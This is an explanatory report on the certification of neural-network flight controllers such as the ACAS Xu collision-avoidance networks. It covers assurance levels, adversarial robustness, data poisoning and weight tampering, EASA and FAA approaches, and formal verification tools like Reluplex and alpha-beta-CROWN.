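# Adversarial robustness and model integrity in the certification of learned flight and navigation controllers

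## Learned controllers, aircraft certification and three ways to attack a network

A learned controller is a flight-control, guidance or navigation function, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation, not from rules an engineer wrote. Before it can fly on a commercial aircraft, an aviation authority has to certify the design by finding that the evidence shows compliance with the safety rules. Those rules were developed for hardware that wears out and software that people write line by line, and they suit neural networks poorly even when nobody intends harm.

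The possibility of an attack makes learned controllers even harder to certify. An attacker can alter a network's inputs, its training data, or its stored parameters. Adversarial robustness is a network's ability to keep giving acceptable outputs when someone deliberately changes its inputs. Model integrity means that the network in service is the intended one, trained on the intended data and unaltered since. Engineers and regulators do not yet agree on what evidence would establish either property well enough for an aircraft.

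### Neural networks as controllers

A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies every number from the layer before by a stored weight, adds the products together with a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). In the notation of Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, if V₍ᵢ₋₁₎ is the list of values in one layer, the next hidden layer is

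Vᵢ = ReLU(Wᵢ V₍ᵢ₋₁₎ + Bᵢ)

where Wᵢ is the table of weights and Bᵢ the list of biases. Training sets these numbers. An algorithm starts from random weights, compares the outputs with the wanted ones over many examples, and nudges the weights to shrink the error.

Katz and colleagues give a toy network with one input, two hidden units and one output. The weights into the hidden units are 1 and −1, and so are the weights out of them, so the output is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x for every x. Showing this requires checking two cases, x positive and x negative. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, which is too many to check by hand.

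A network's inputs matter as much as its size. Some controllers map a few measured quantities, such as distances and speeds, to a command. Others take a camera image, and even a greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels supplies 40,000 inputs. An engineer can specify what a collision-avoidance function should do when another aircraft is half a mile ahead and closing, but nobody can specify which arrays of 40,000 brightness values show a runway. To falsify a measured speed, an attacker must gain access to a sensor or a data link, but anyone can change part of a camera's input by placing objects in the scene.

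### The ACAS Xu networks

The standard example of the first kind comes from ACAS Xu, the variant of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. Its designers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a decision process with uncertain outcomes and computed a lookup table with a score for every manoeuvre in every state. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing some entries where the scores varied smoothly shrank it by a factor of 180, to 600 million numbers and a little over 2 GB. That was still too large for existing certified avionics, and certifying new aircraft computers is slow and expensive. They estimated that anything under 120 MB would fit on the existing computers. A neural network trained to imitate the table took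 up 2.4 MB.

Seven quantities describe the encounter: the distance to the intruder, the angle to it, its relative heading, the two aircraft's speeds, the time until vertical separation is lost, and the previous advisory. The five possible advisories are clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, where weak means turning at 1.5 degrees per second and strong at 3.0. The single large network needed fifty times as much computing time as the table, so Julian and colleagues trained a small network for each of 45 fixed combinations of the last two quantities. Each small network has five inputs and five outputs. Published sizes vary because more than one build exists. Julian's small networks have six hidden layers of 45 units, and the highest score determines the advisory. The networks that Katz and colleagues analysed have 300 ReLUs over six hidden layers, and the lowest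 score determines it.

The final set of 45 networks did about as well as the table in 10 million simulated encounters. The probability of a near mid-air collision per encounter was 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with the networks and 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table, though the networks' advice reversed somewhat more often. An earlier set, trained before two changes to the training data, had a clearly worse probability of 1.846 × 10⁻⁴. Julian and colleagues concede that no number of simulations guarantees correct behaviour in every state.

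The ACAS Xu networks are prototypes. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes the system as tables of several gigabytes, and proposes to shrink them without a neural network. The networks are therefore best regarded as a benchmark, and an easy one, because they are small, have few inputs, and come with a table that gives the right answer at 120 million points.

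### How certification grades a failure

To certify large aeroplanes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classifies failures by the severity of their effects and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class. The limits below come from the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The last column gives the assurance level, which is the grade of rigour required of software whose failure could have that effect. The mapping for levels A to D comes from Rapita Systems, a vendor of software-testing tools.

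| Severity | Typical effect | Ceiling per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin, discomfort | 10⁻³ (for reference) | D |
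| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E |

The strictest limit, less than one failure in a billion hours, is derived from a target for the whole aircraft. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, that target is less than one accident in 10 million hours, and if a large aircraft has about a hundred potentially fatal failure conditions, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. A separate rule is that no single failure may lead to catastrophe. A design in which one network's wrong output could by itself destroy the aircraft would be hard to reconcile with that rule, however rare the wrong output.

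Testing cannot practically demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, because a billion flight hours is about 114,000 years. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex functions is impossible or impractical, and lets applicants rely instead on development assurance, a disciplined process meant to keep errors out that becomes stricter as the possible harm grows. For software, the accepted standard is DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. By Rapita's count, level A has 71 objectives and level C has 62. Under the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017), an applicant should satisfy every objective for the assigned level and produce the records that show it. The level is therefore a substitute for a measured failure rate.

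Much of this work is tracing. Engineers break each system requirement down into software requirements and then into code, and every piece of code must trace back to a requirement that justifies it. They write tests from the requirements and then perform structural coverage analysis, which Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* describes as showing which parts of the code those tests exercised. Code that no test reached is a sign that either a test is missing or no requirement calls for that code.

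### Why coverage says little about a network

Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "alert if the intruder is near and closing", three tests suffice: near and closing, near but not closing, and closing but not near. This coverage is informative for handwritten code because the decisions in the code determine how it behaves.

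A network's code is a loop that multiplies, adds and takes a maximum. The weights determine its behaviour, but a coverage tool treats them as data. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (of Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace) point out that every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so a single test case can reach 100% coverage. The experiments in *DeepXplore* (2017) support this, with ten random inputs running every line of code for all the networks tested. The same ten inputs never exceeded 34% neuron coverage, a stricter measure that counts a neuron only when a test drives its output above a set threshold. On networks for a large image-recognition task, they stayed below 2%.

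One response is to apply the criteria to the network's units. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes versions of MC/DC in which tests must show that each unit in one layer independently affects each unit in the next, and it expects certification procedures to adopt them. However, *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) argues that classical MC/DC is trivial for networks with a smooth activation function, which contain no branches, and intractable for ReLU networks, where every unit is a branch. It adds that no one can enforce a meaning for a neuron the way a programmer gives one to a condition in a program.

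In *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020), researchers built 200 test sets of 1,000 images each for one image classifier and compared each set's MC/DC-style coverage with its share of adversarial inputs. The correlation was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial inputs. The experiment covered only one network and one kind of attack, but an applicant who offered high coverage as evidence of robustness to adversarial inputs would need to explain this result.

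Tracing also fails, because no requirement corresponds to an individual weight. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that the intended behaviour of a learned function emerges from the training data instead of from a written "shall". This is less of a problem for ACAS Xu, whose table serves as a specification, than for a network that finds runways in camera images, which has only its labelled examples to serve as one.

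### Three ways to attack a network

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides the usual vocabulary for attacks. It sorts them by the stage at which they happen and by what the attacker controls.

An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately changed, often slightly, to make the network give a wrong output. This kind of attack, called evasion in the taxonomy, happens after deployment and alters only the network's inputs. The attacker can do this by changing a physical object. In one case that Vassilev and colleagues cite, black and white stickers on road signs defeated a sign classifier. Keeping the weights secret offers limited protection, because inputs designed against a substitute network often work against the real one.

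Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker inserts or modifies training examples so that the network learns the wrong thing. The attacker then needs no access to the aircraft. A special case is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. To plant and use one through the data, the attacker must control some training examples and, later, an input that carries the trigger. The real incidents in the taxonomy, including Microsoft's Tay chatbot and Google's spam filter, all involved systems that kept learning from the public after release. The FAA's first approvals are for networks frozen before deployment, so an attacker can poison them only during the months of data collection and training.

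Weight tampering changes the stored numbers of a network after training, either in a file or in the memory of the computer that runs it. The taxonomy fits this attack less well. Its "model poisoning" category covers someone who controls the model's parameters, such as a dishonest supplier, but Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platform where a model runs to ordinary cybersecurity. Altering a few weights in an aircraft's memory is both model poisoning and a platform attack, so nobody may easily end up responsible for preventing it.

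### Robustness, and the trouble with averages

Robustness to adversarial inputs has an exact definition. Write N(x) for the advisory that the network selects on input x. Katz and colleagues call the network δ-locally robust at x if

N(x′) = N(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ

where ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the largest change in any single input. The robustness radius at x is the size of change up to which this holds:

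r(x) = sup { δ : N(x′) = N(x) whenever ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ }

For a controller that outputs a continuous command, such as a rudder angle, the condition becomes |N(x′) − N(x)| ≤ ε for some tolerance ε. Katz and colleagues checked one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrarily chosen points. At three points, no change of up to 0.1 altered the advisory, but at the other two, the smallest change that altered it was between 0.025 and 0.05. If the inputs are scaled to unit range, as in Julian's networks, a change of 0.025 is 2.5% of each input's range.

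A network can be robust under this definition and still be wrong, because it can give the same bad advisory throughout the neighbourhood. The radius within which the advisory stays the same shrinks to zero at the boundary between one advisory and the next. No network that gives more than one advisory can therefore have a positive radius everywhere, and someone has to decide where a small radius is tolerable. What the guarantee covers also depends on how distance is measured. A guarantee about tiny changes to all pixels does not cover a sticker, which changes a few pixels a great deal.

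Still, the radius describes the worst case, while accuracy is an average. Julian's single large network disagreed with the table on 2.02% of the 120 million states, or about 2.4 million. Many of these may be near-ties where either turn would do, and the network did better than the table in simulated encounters, which sample states roughly as traffic would. But if an attacker can search for a bad state and bring it about, its rarity in ordinary traffic offers no protection, and an average probability per flight hour no longer describes the risk.

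### Four views of what evidence should count

Proponents of learning assurance would extend the existing approach to data and training, so that applicants would rely on a planned and audited process for these as they now do for software. Researchers in formal verification want mathematical proofs about the trained network itself, covering every input in a defined set. Advocates of runtime assurance would leave the network untrusted and certify a simple monitor that can override it and hand over to a backup controller. Security specialists argue that safety evidence is mostly produced on the assumption that no one is attacking the system, and that applicants should have to show separately that it can withstand attack.

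## The case for assuring how the network is built

Aviation authorities rely on a disciplined development process for flight software and have never required a proof that the software is correct. Supporters of learning assurance want to treat neural networks the same way. Errors can enter a network at fairly few points: the description of the conditions it will meet, the data, the labels, the training run, and the conversion for the aircraft's computer. Engineers can put a check at each point and document the result.

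The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and a joint committee of two standards organisations, SAE International and EUROCAE, have both worked this idea out in detail. The committee's members come from industry, universities and the authorities. SAE calls the committee G-34 and its draft standard ARP6983; EUROCAE calls them WG-114 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a briefing for the FAA, explains that the committee leaves the existing standards for systems, software and hardware alone and adds rules only for the part that learns. In the committee's view, a deployed network is software, and it is either correct or not.

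The argument is strongest for model integrity. Nobody can tell from a network's weights which data it was trained on, and only a record made during development can show this directly. When labelled examples are the only specification, as for a network that detects runways, much of the assurance must also come from those examples and how engineers chose them.

EASA's March 2024 concept paper defines learning assurance as "planned and systematic actions" that give adequate confidence that "errors in a data-driven learning process have been identified and corrected". The finished component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance and have "sufficient generalisation and robustness capabilities". Generalisation means performing well on inputs that were not in the training data. The definition does not quantify "adequate" or "sufficient", so how strict the standard is depends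 on the detailed objectives and on what an applicant can offer to meet them.

### The W-shaped life cycle

Engineers often draw the development of a system as a V. The left arm descends from requirements for the whole aircraft to the code, and the right arm climbs through tests of larger and larger assemblies. For a learned component, such as a network that finds runways in camera images, EASA adds a second V, which turns the outline into a W.

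The applicant first writes requirements for the constituent, which is EASA's term for the network together with the ordinary code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. These requirements cover function, safety, security, interfaces and the detection of inputs unlike those the network should handle. Next the applicant specifies the operational design domain as ranges of parameters. For the runway finder, the parameters might include altitude, time of day, brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. One range can depend on another, and the network's domain can be narrower than that of the system around it, for instance by excluding fog. Specialists then review whether the list is correct and complete.

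The next stage is data management, in which engineers collect images from across the domain, label and clean them, and divide them into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to choose between candidate networks, and they hold back the test set for the final measurement.

Before training, the applicant records the architecture, the learning algorithm, the loss function (the error that training tries to reduce), the method for setting the initial weights, and the target performance. After training, the applicant documents the training curves and shows that the process is reproducible. The applicant then verifies the model by measuring the trained network's performance on the test set and checking it against the requirements. If the network falls short, the engineers go back to the data or the training settings. They may then need a new test set,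 because the old one has influenced the design.

Implementation begins when the engineers freeze the network. They turn its weights into constants, remove the parts used only for training, convert the file to a format that the aircraft's computer can run, and perhaps switch to simpler arithmetic. EASA asks the applicant to identify each transformation and check whether it changed the network's behaviour. Existing software rules cover most of the remaining work, but many networks run on graphics processors, which have peculiarities that existing hardware guidance does not address.

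For integration, the applicant repeats the tests on the converted network, runs it on the target computer, and connects it to the real sensors and neighbouring systems. A closing review confirms that every step is complete and that the performance tests covered all pairs of domain parameters. With five parameters, each divided into ten ranges, there are 1,000 pairs of ranges but 100,000 full combinations, so the tests can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present at once.

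The applicant keeps the data sets, tools and network versions under configuration control throughout. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that an auditor can then trace a delivered network back to a known data set and training run.

### What EASA would accept as evidence

EASA asks for data that is accurate, traceable, complete and representative. Data is complete if it covers every part of the domain. An applicant can check this by dividing the domain into boxes, one for each combination of parameter ranges, and counting the examples in each. It is representative if the examples occur in the right proportions. For a measurable quantity such as altitude, standard statistical tests can compare the sample with the expected distribution. EASA concedes that such checks may be too shallow for images, because nobody can list all the backgrounds against which a runway might appear.

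To show traceability, the applicant must be able to reproduce every operation between the source data and the final data sets. The test set must share no examples with the training and validation sets, and should ideally come from real data. EASA makes an exception for networks that imitate a trusted model, which would apply to the ACAS Xu networks because they imitate a lookup table. Separate provisions for organisations cover deliberate corruption of the data.

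Generalisation is harder to show. Let E_in be the error on the training data and E_out the expected error in operation. EASA asks for a bound on the gap between them, in the form

P( |E_out − E_in| < ε ) > 1 − δ

where ε is the tolerated gap and δ the tolerated chance that the bound fails, taken over the training sets that the applicant might have drawn. Statistical learning theory supplies such bounds. For N training examples, and a family of models whose VC dimension is d (the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way), one of them is

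|E_out − E_in| < √[ (d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N ]

The bound tightens with more data and loosens with a more complex model. Suppose d is 10,000, which is modest given that one of Julian's small ACAS Xu networks has about 11,000 weights and biases. With a million examples and δ = 0.001, the gap could be as large as 0.23, so the bound is useless. Lowering the bound to 0.001 would take about 170 billion examples.

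EASA acknowledges that bounds for large networks are often too loose without an unreasonable amount of data. In the meantime, it points applicants to bounds they can calculate from a large test set, whatever the model's complexity. By Hoeffding's inequality, a million independent test examples would put the true error rate no more than about 0.002 above the measured one, with the same confidence. That margin is still far from a ceiling such as 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, even though one wrong output is not necessarily a failure.

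All these bounds also assume that inputs in service come from the same distribution as the data. An attacker chooses the inputs, so even a tight generalisation bound does not limit the damage an attacker can do.

EASA has two objectives for how a trained network reacts to changed inputs: stability and robustness. For stability, the applicant tests the network across the whole domain with ordinary disturbances, such as sensor noise, of a size that would naturally occur there. For robustness, the applicant tests adverse conditions, including rare conditions, inputs from outside the domain, and "adversarial" cases, which EASA defines as ones that do not follow from the requirements but might disrupt the network. Engineers can use an optimisation program to search for adversarial cases as an attacker would, then add them to the training data and retrain the network.

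This goes further than ordinary software testing, but it has gaps. EASA does not prescribe a robustness radius, and the applicant proposes the acceptable levels. If a search finds no adversarial input, a better search may still find one. Formal methods could rule such inputs out, but EASA notes that so far they seem to work only locally, around individual inputs. The network is also converted before it flies, and EASA's list of tests for the converted version includes rare conditions and inputs from outside the domain but no adversarial cases. The evidence about attacks on the original network applies to the aircraft only if the conversion preserved the relevant behaviour.

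### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP) project to find methods that could satisfy the hardest of these objectives. The project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with a budget of €1.475 million (EASA, 2024). The contractors were Airbus Protect, the French national testing laboratory, and Numalis, which sells software for the formal analysis of networks. *MLEAP*, by Belkacem, Ioualalen and colleagues, summarises their experiments on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in photographs of aircraft, and ACAS Xu.

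They identified more than fifteen factors that affect the completeness and representativeness of the data, and found no tool that could isolate even some of them. The methods they tried gave only vague information and needed expert interpretation. They also describe a conflict between EASA's two goals, because rare cases have to appear more often in the training data than in real life for the network to learn them, which makes the data less representative.

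For moderately sized networks, some generalisation bounds were precise enough to give confidence that performance on the test set would persist, but the bounds computed for deep networks were inconclusive. Some published measures correlate negatively with generalisation, so an applicant who relied on them could pick the worse network. Two attempts to correct for the imbalance in ACAS Xu's training data brought no clear improvement.

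On robustness, Belkacem and colleagues conclude that engineers can verify most properties only locally, unless the network has few inputs. They compared empirical methods, which rely on field trials, benchmarks and expert judgement; statistical methods, which rely on measurements over large samples; and formal methods, which rely on mathematical analysis of the network. The table gives some of their judgements about suitability, not measured results.

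| Purpose | Empirical | Statistical | Formal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the trained network | Possible, with limited confidence | Suitable | Suitable |
| Robustness in rare cases | Only for very specific catastrophic scenarios | Suitable | In combination with statistics |
| Which states the system can reach | Not suitable | Not suitable | Suitable |
| Scaling up | Needs human effort | By sampling | Locally |

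They recommend combining the methods, and suggest using empirical ones alone only for low-criticality applications. This is reasonable for natural disturbances, since a large sample will usually contain the common ones. Sampling is much less reassuring against an attacker who searches for a single bad image, because no feasible sample comes close to covering all possible images.

In two years, a well-qualified group developed usable methods for small networks with few inputs, but much weaker ones for networks that process camera images. EASA can still ask for a generalisation bound or a robustness test for the image networks, but an applicant may have little useful evidence to submit.

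### Why the guidance stops at level C

For now, EASA will not accept learned components at level A or B, citing limited experience in service and a lack of available methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives at those levels. It will accept unsupervised learning, in which the training data has no labels, only at level D, partly because generalisation is even harder to bound. The committee's draft also allows nothing above level C. If the safety assessment calls for a higher level, the applicant cannot use the standard. SAE International and EUROCAE present this restriction as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. The committee has not agreed on what guidance for levels A and B should contain, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

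This limit exists because confidence in the existing software process rests partly on decades of safe flight with software built that way, and learning assurance has no such record. Service at levels C and D will gradually supply one, but mostly for ordinary conditions, since a fleet could fly for years without meeting an attacker.

In conventional systems, designers can sometimes assign a lower assurance level to individual parts if independent parts back each other up. EASA does not allow this for parts inside the learned constituent.

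Both bodies also restrict how the network may learn. The committee's first issue covers only supervised learning, in which every example has a label against which engineers can measure errors. Both bodies require offline learning, which keeps the weights fixed in service. A network that kept learning in flight would soon differ from the one the engineers tested, and the evidence would no longer apply to it.

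These restrictions leave out reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, usually in simulation. This is a natural way to train a controller because nobody has to supply the right command for every situation. The 2024 guidance therefore suits a runway detector, or a network that imitates a table, better than it suits a network that learned to fly in a simulator.

### The state of the rules in December 2026

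EASA has begun to turn its concept papers into regulation. Its Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which EASA drew up in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA published the notice on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Unmanned Airspace reports that the consultation lasted three months and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to add the general framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation. The first proposal covers AI that assists people (EASA's Level 1) and AI that works in a team with them (Level 2). These levels describe how much authority the AI has and are separate from the assurance levels A to E.

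In June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper for comment until 12 August. The two main additions are guidance on further techniques, including reinforcement learning, and coverage of Level 3 (advanced automation), in which the human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). With these additions, the proposed guidance extends to learned controllers that train in simulation and act without a pilot's approval.

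A summary on a personal blog, mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), describes another change, under which an AI system's required assurance level could drop by one if the system demonstrably makes operations safer overall. This would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions. If that account is right, EASA is considering more flexibility than it offered in 2024. The safety benefit would presumably be an average over normal operations, and an attack could eliminate it.

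The committee's standard is late. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot and aimed to publish in June 2026. As of December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. An analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027. The first issue also excludes information security, for which the committee is preparing a separate report.

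### The FAA's objection

The FAA has started with individual projects instead of a general standard. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the agency plans to use existing processes wherever they suffice, begin with low-criticality functions, and write broader rules once it has learned from real applications. It will first approve frozen networks, which it calls "learned" AI to distinguish them from "learning" AI, which continues to change in service. The agency also cautions against treating AI as a person, since designers and developers remain accountable for what it does.

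The FAA objects that ED-324 concentrates on the development process and does not sufficiently address the deployed network. In meetings with industry, the agency has described six characteristics by which it would judge a network. It expects applicants to set requirements for each one and show that the deployed system meets them.

| Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Precision | How closely the outputs agree with the expected outputs in the data |
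| Behaviour | The outputs for inputs inside the operational design domain (intended behaviour) and outside it (unintended behaviour) |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of the error in use |
| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good an output is |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes |
| Data completeness | Whether the data covers all valid input values |

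The FAA is right that a careful process can produce a poor network. In the ACAS Xu project, for example, only simulated encounters with the finished networks showed that the earlier set was worse than the final one.

Supporters of learning assurance can reply that EASA's life cycle also includes tests of the finished network, and that the FAA itself accepts process evidence for ordinary software. That is fair, but the records of a training run are weaker evidence than code traced to requirements, because they show where the weights came from but not what any of them does.

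The FAA's list also has gaps in its coverage of attacks. Most of the six characteristics are averages. Sensitivity comes closest to a robustness radius, but its definition does not specify whether the applicant must find the most harmful change or only a typical one. The definition of unintended behaviour covers only inputs from outside the domain. An image with a few altered pixels can fall within every specified range of altitude, weather and light, so a wrong output would count as an ordinary error and have little effect on the average. Tests of the finished network also would not show which data it was trained on, so even an authority that judged only the deployed network would need development records to establish its integrity.

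### The Recommended Cruise Level network

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, gave the FAA a real case to work on. Its Recommended Cruise Level function uses a compact neural network to suggest the best altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins deliberately chose a function at level D, where the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. This account comes from Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, so it is partly the company's own.

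Collins began with a white paper that described the network's design and operational design domain, the training data and procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. It then used the FAA's issue paper process, in which the agency and an applicant settle how to handle a feature that existing guidance does not cover. Collins and the FAA agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper that applies to several of its equipment standards. Although the network was only one part of a larger piece of software, it received no relief from the usual requirements on that account.

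The agreement settles what evidence Collins has to provide but does not certify the equipment. Still, it shows that existing rules can accommodate a neural network, at least for advice that a pilot can ignore. It also suggests that the two authorities differ less in practice than in principle, since much of what Collins submitted concerned data and training. None of the evidence that Bezzecchi and colleagues list concerns deliberate interference. That may be acceptable at level D, but it makes the case a poor precedent for a network that controls the aircraft.

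In Europe, several manufacturers have applied to EASA under special conditions based on the concept papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025. When EASA announced Proposed Issue 03 in June 2026, it did not name any approved systems.

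## The case for proving properties of the trained network

Tests only show what a network does on the inputs tried. The inputs to the ACAS Xu networks are continuous, so there are always untried values between any two tested ones. Researchers in formal verification therefore want to prove that a property holds for a whole set of inputs. If the proof is correct, the property holds for every input in that set, including any that an attacker might choose.

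A frozen network is easier to analyse than ordinary software in one respect. It performs the same sequence of multiplications, additions and maxima on every input, with no loop whose length depends on the data. An engineer can therefore write the whole network as one very long formula and reason about that.

### Input regions and output conditions

A property in this field has two parts: a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for the ACAS Xu networks. One of them concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and closing, and its region is

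1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960

where ρ is the distance in feet, θ the angle to the intruder and ψ its relative heading in radians, and the last two quantities are the aircraft's speeds in feet per second. A relative heading of π, about 3.14, means that the two aircraft are flying in opposite directions. The condition is that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest, and therefore winning, score.

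A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether such a property holds. It looks for a counterexample, an input inside the region whose output breaks the condition. If it finds one, anyone can check the result by running the network once on that input. If it proves that none exists, the property holds throughout the region. It may also run out of time and give no answer.

Robustness to adversarial inputs can be stated in the same form, with everything within δ of a chosen input as the region and an unchanged advisory as the condition. A verifier can bracket the robustness radius by repeating the check for different values of δ. Larger regions take longer to check. At one of the five points that Katz and colleagues tried, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1.

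They also define a global version, which compares two copies of the network on any two inputs within δ of each other and requires every score to differ by at most ε. This would cover all inputs instead of one neighbourhood at a time. The proof has to handle twice as many units and is no longer restricted to a small region, and in 2017 they could complete it only for small networks.

### Why the problem is hard

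A ReLU is either active, passing its input on, or inactive, outputting zero, and it is linear in each state. Fixing the state of every unit makes the whole network a linear function, so linear programming can quickly check whether any input in the region breaks the condition. But each combination of states is a separate linear problem, and *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that a solver may have to check as many as 2ⁿ of them for a network with n units.

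Katz and colleagues proved that no clever shortcut is likely to avoid this for every network, because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete. Their proof translates a famous hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate that clause:

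1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + (1 − c)))

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true and 0 if none is. The results for n clauses sum to n exactly when the assignment satisfies all of them. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the network's output can equal n would therefore solve any 3-SAT problem quickly, and nobody knows a fast method for that.

The inputs to a network are real numbers, so the construction also has to exclude values between 0 and 1. The expression that Katz and colleagues print for this mistakenly allows 0.5 as well, but the theorem still holds because the error can be corrected. Requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) = 0 for every input x from 0 to 1 allows only 0 and 1.

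NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so every verifier will probably be slow on some networks. But the networks engineers want to fly may be much easier to verify than one built to encode a logic puzzle.

### A small example

Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

This is the earlier toy network with one sign changed, and it computes the absolute value of x. Suppose the property to prove is that y is at most 1.5. The true maximum is 1, so the property holds, but a verifier has to establish this without trying every x.

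Interval bound propagation, the method that requires the least computation, passes lower and upper bounds through the network. Since x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x, and each ReLU outputs something between 0 and 1. Their sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the property. The method bounds each unit separately, so it does not account for the fact that both depend on the same x and cannot both output 1.

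Linear relaxation keeps track of that dependence. If the input z to a ReLU lies between ℓ and u, with ℓ negative and u positive, the ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two endpoints:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ) / (u − ℓ)

Here ℓ = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding these bounds cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property.

Splitting the input range at 0 also works. For x between 0 and 1, the second unit is inactive and y = x, which is at most 1. For x between −1 and 0, the first unit is inactive and y = −x, which is also at most 1. Even plain interval bounds are exact on each half.

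### From the example to a working verifier

The best current tools combine relaxation with splitting. α,β-CROWN, a verifier developed mainly at the University of Illinois, is the leading one. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write its task as showing that F(x) > 0 for every x in a box ℓ ≤ x ≤ u. In the small example, F(x) = 1.5 − y. The tool replaces every nonlinear step with straight lines above and below it and combines these into one linear lower bound for the whole network:

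F(x) ≥ a·x + b

A linear function a·x + b is easy to minimize over a box ℓ ≤ x ≤ u, because each input can be set to whichever end of its range makes the total smaller. If a⁺ holds the positive entries of a and a⁻ the negative ones, the minimum is a⁺·ℓ + a⁻·u + b. In the example, a = 0 and b = 0.5, so the minimum is 0.5, which completes the proof.

In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the true functions add up from layer to layer, so the first bound is often too loose. The verifier then uses branch and bound: it splits the problem in two, computes a new bound for each part, discards every part whose bound proves the property, and splits the rest again. The bounds improve because the lines fit more closely on smaller parts. Li and colleagues report that a graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of parts at once.

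A verifier can split the range of an input or the state of a unit. Splitting inputs works well for the ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs. An image network has thousands, and halving each range once would produce too many cases to check, so tools for image networks usually pick a unit that could be active or inactive and treat the two cases separately.

The letters in the tool's name refer to two refinements. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on a ReLU, and the tool adjusts these slopes to get the tightest final bound. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) added a way to use the information from each split (such as "this unit is active") in the bound calculation itself. Linear programming can use that information too, but it takes more computation and does not run on graphics processors.

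### Reluplex on the ACAS Xu networks

Reluplex, the verifier that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, extends the simplex algorithm, a standard method for solving systems of linear constraints. It represents each ReLU by two variables, its input and its output, and at first allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs the violations one at a time. It splits on a unit, considering the active and inactive cases separately, only when that unit has needed five repairs. Often, after it had split on about 10% of the units, the bounds it had derived determined whether each of the others was active or inactive.

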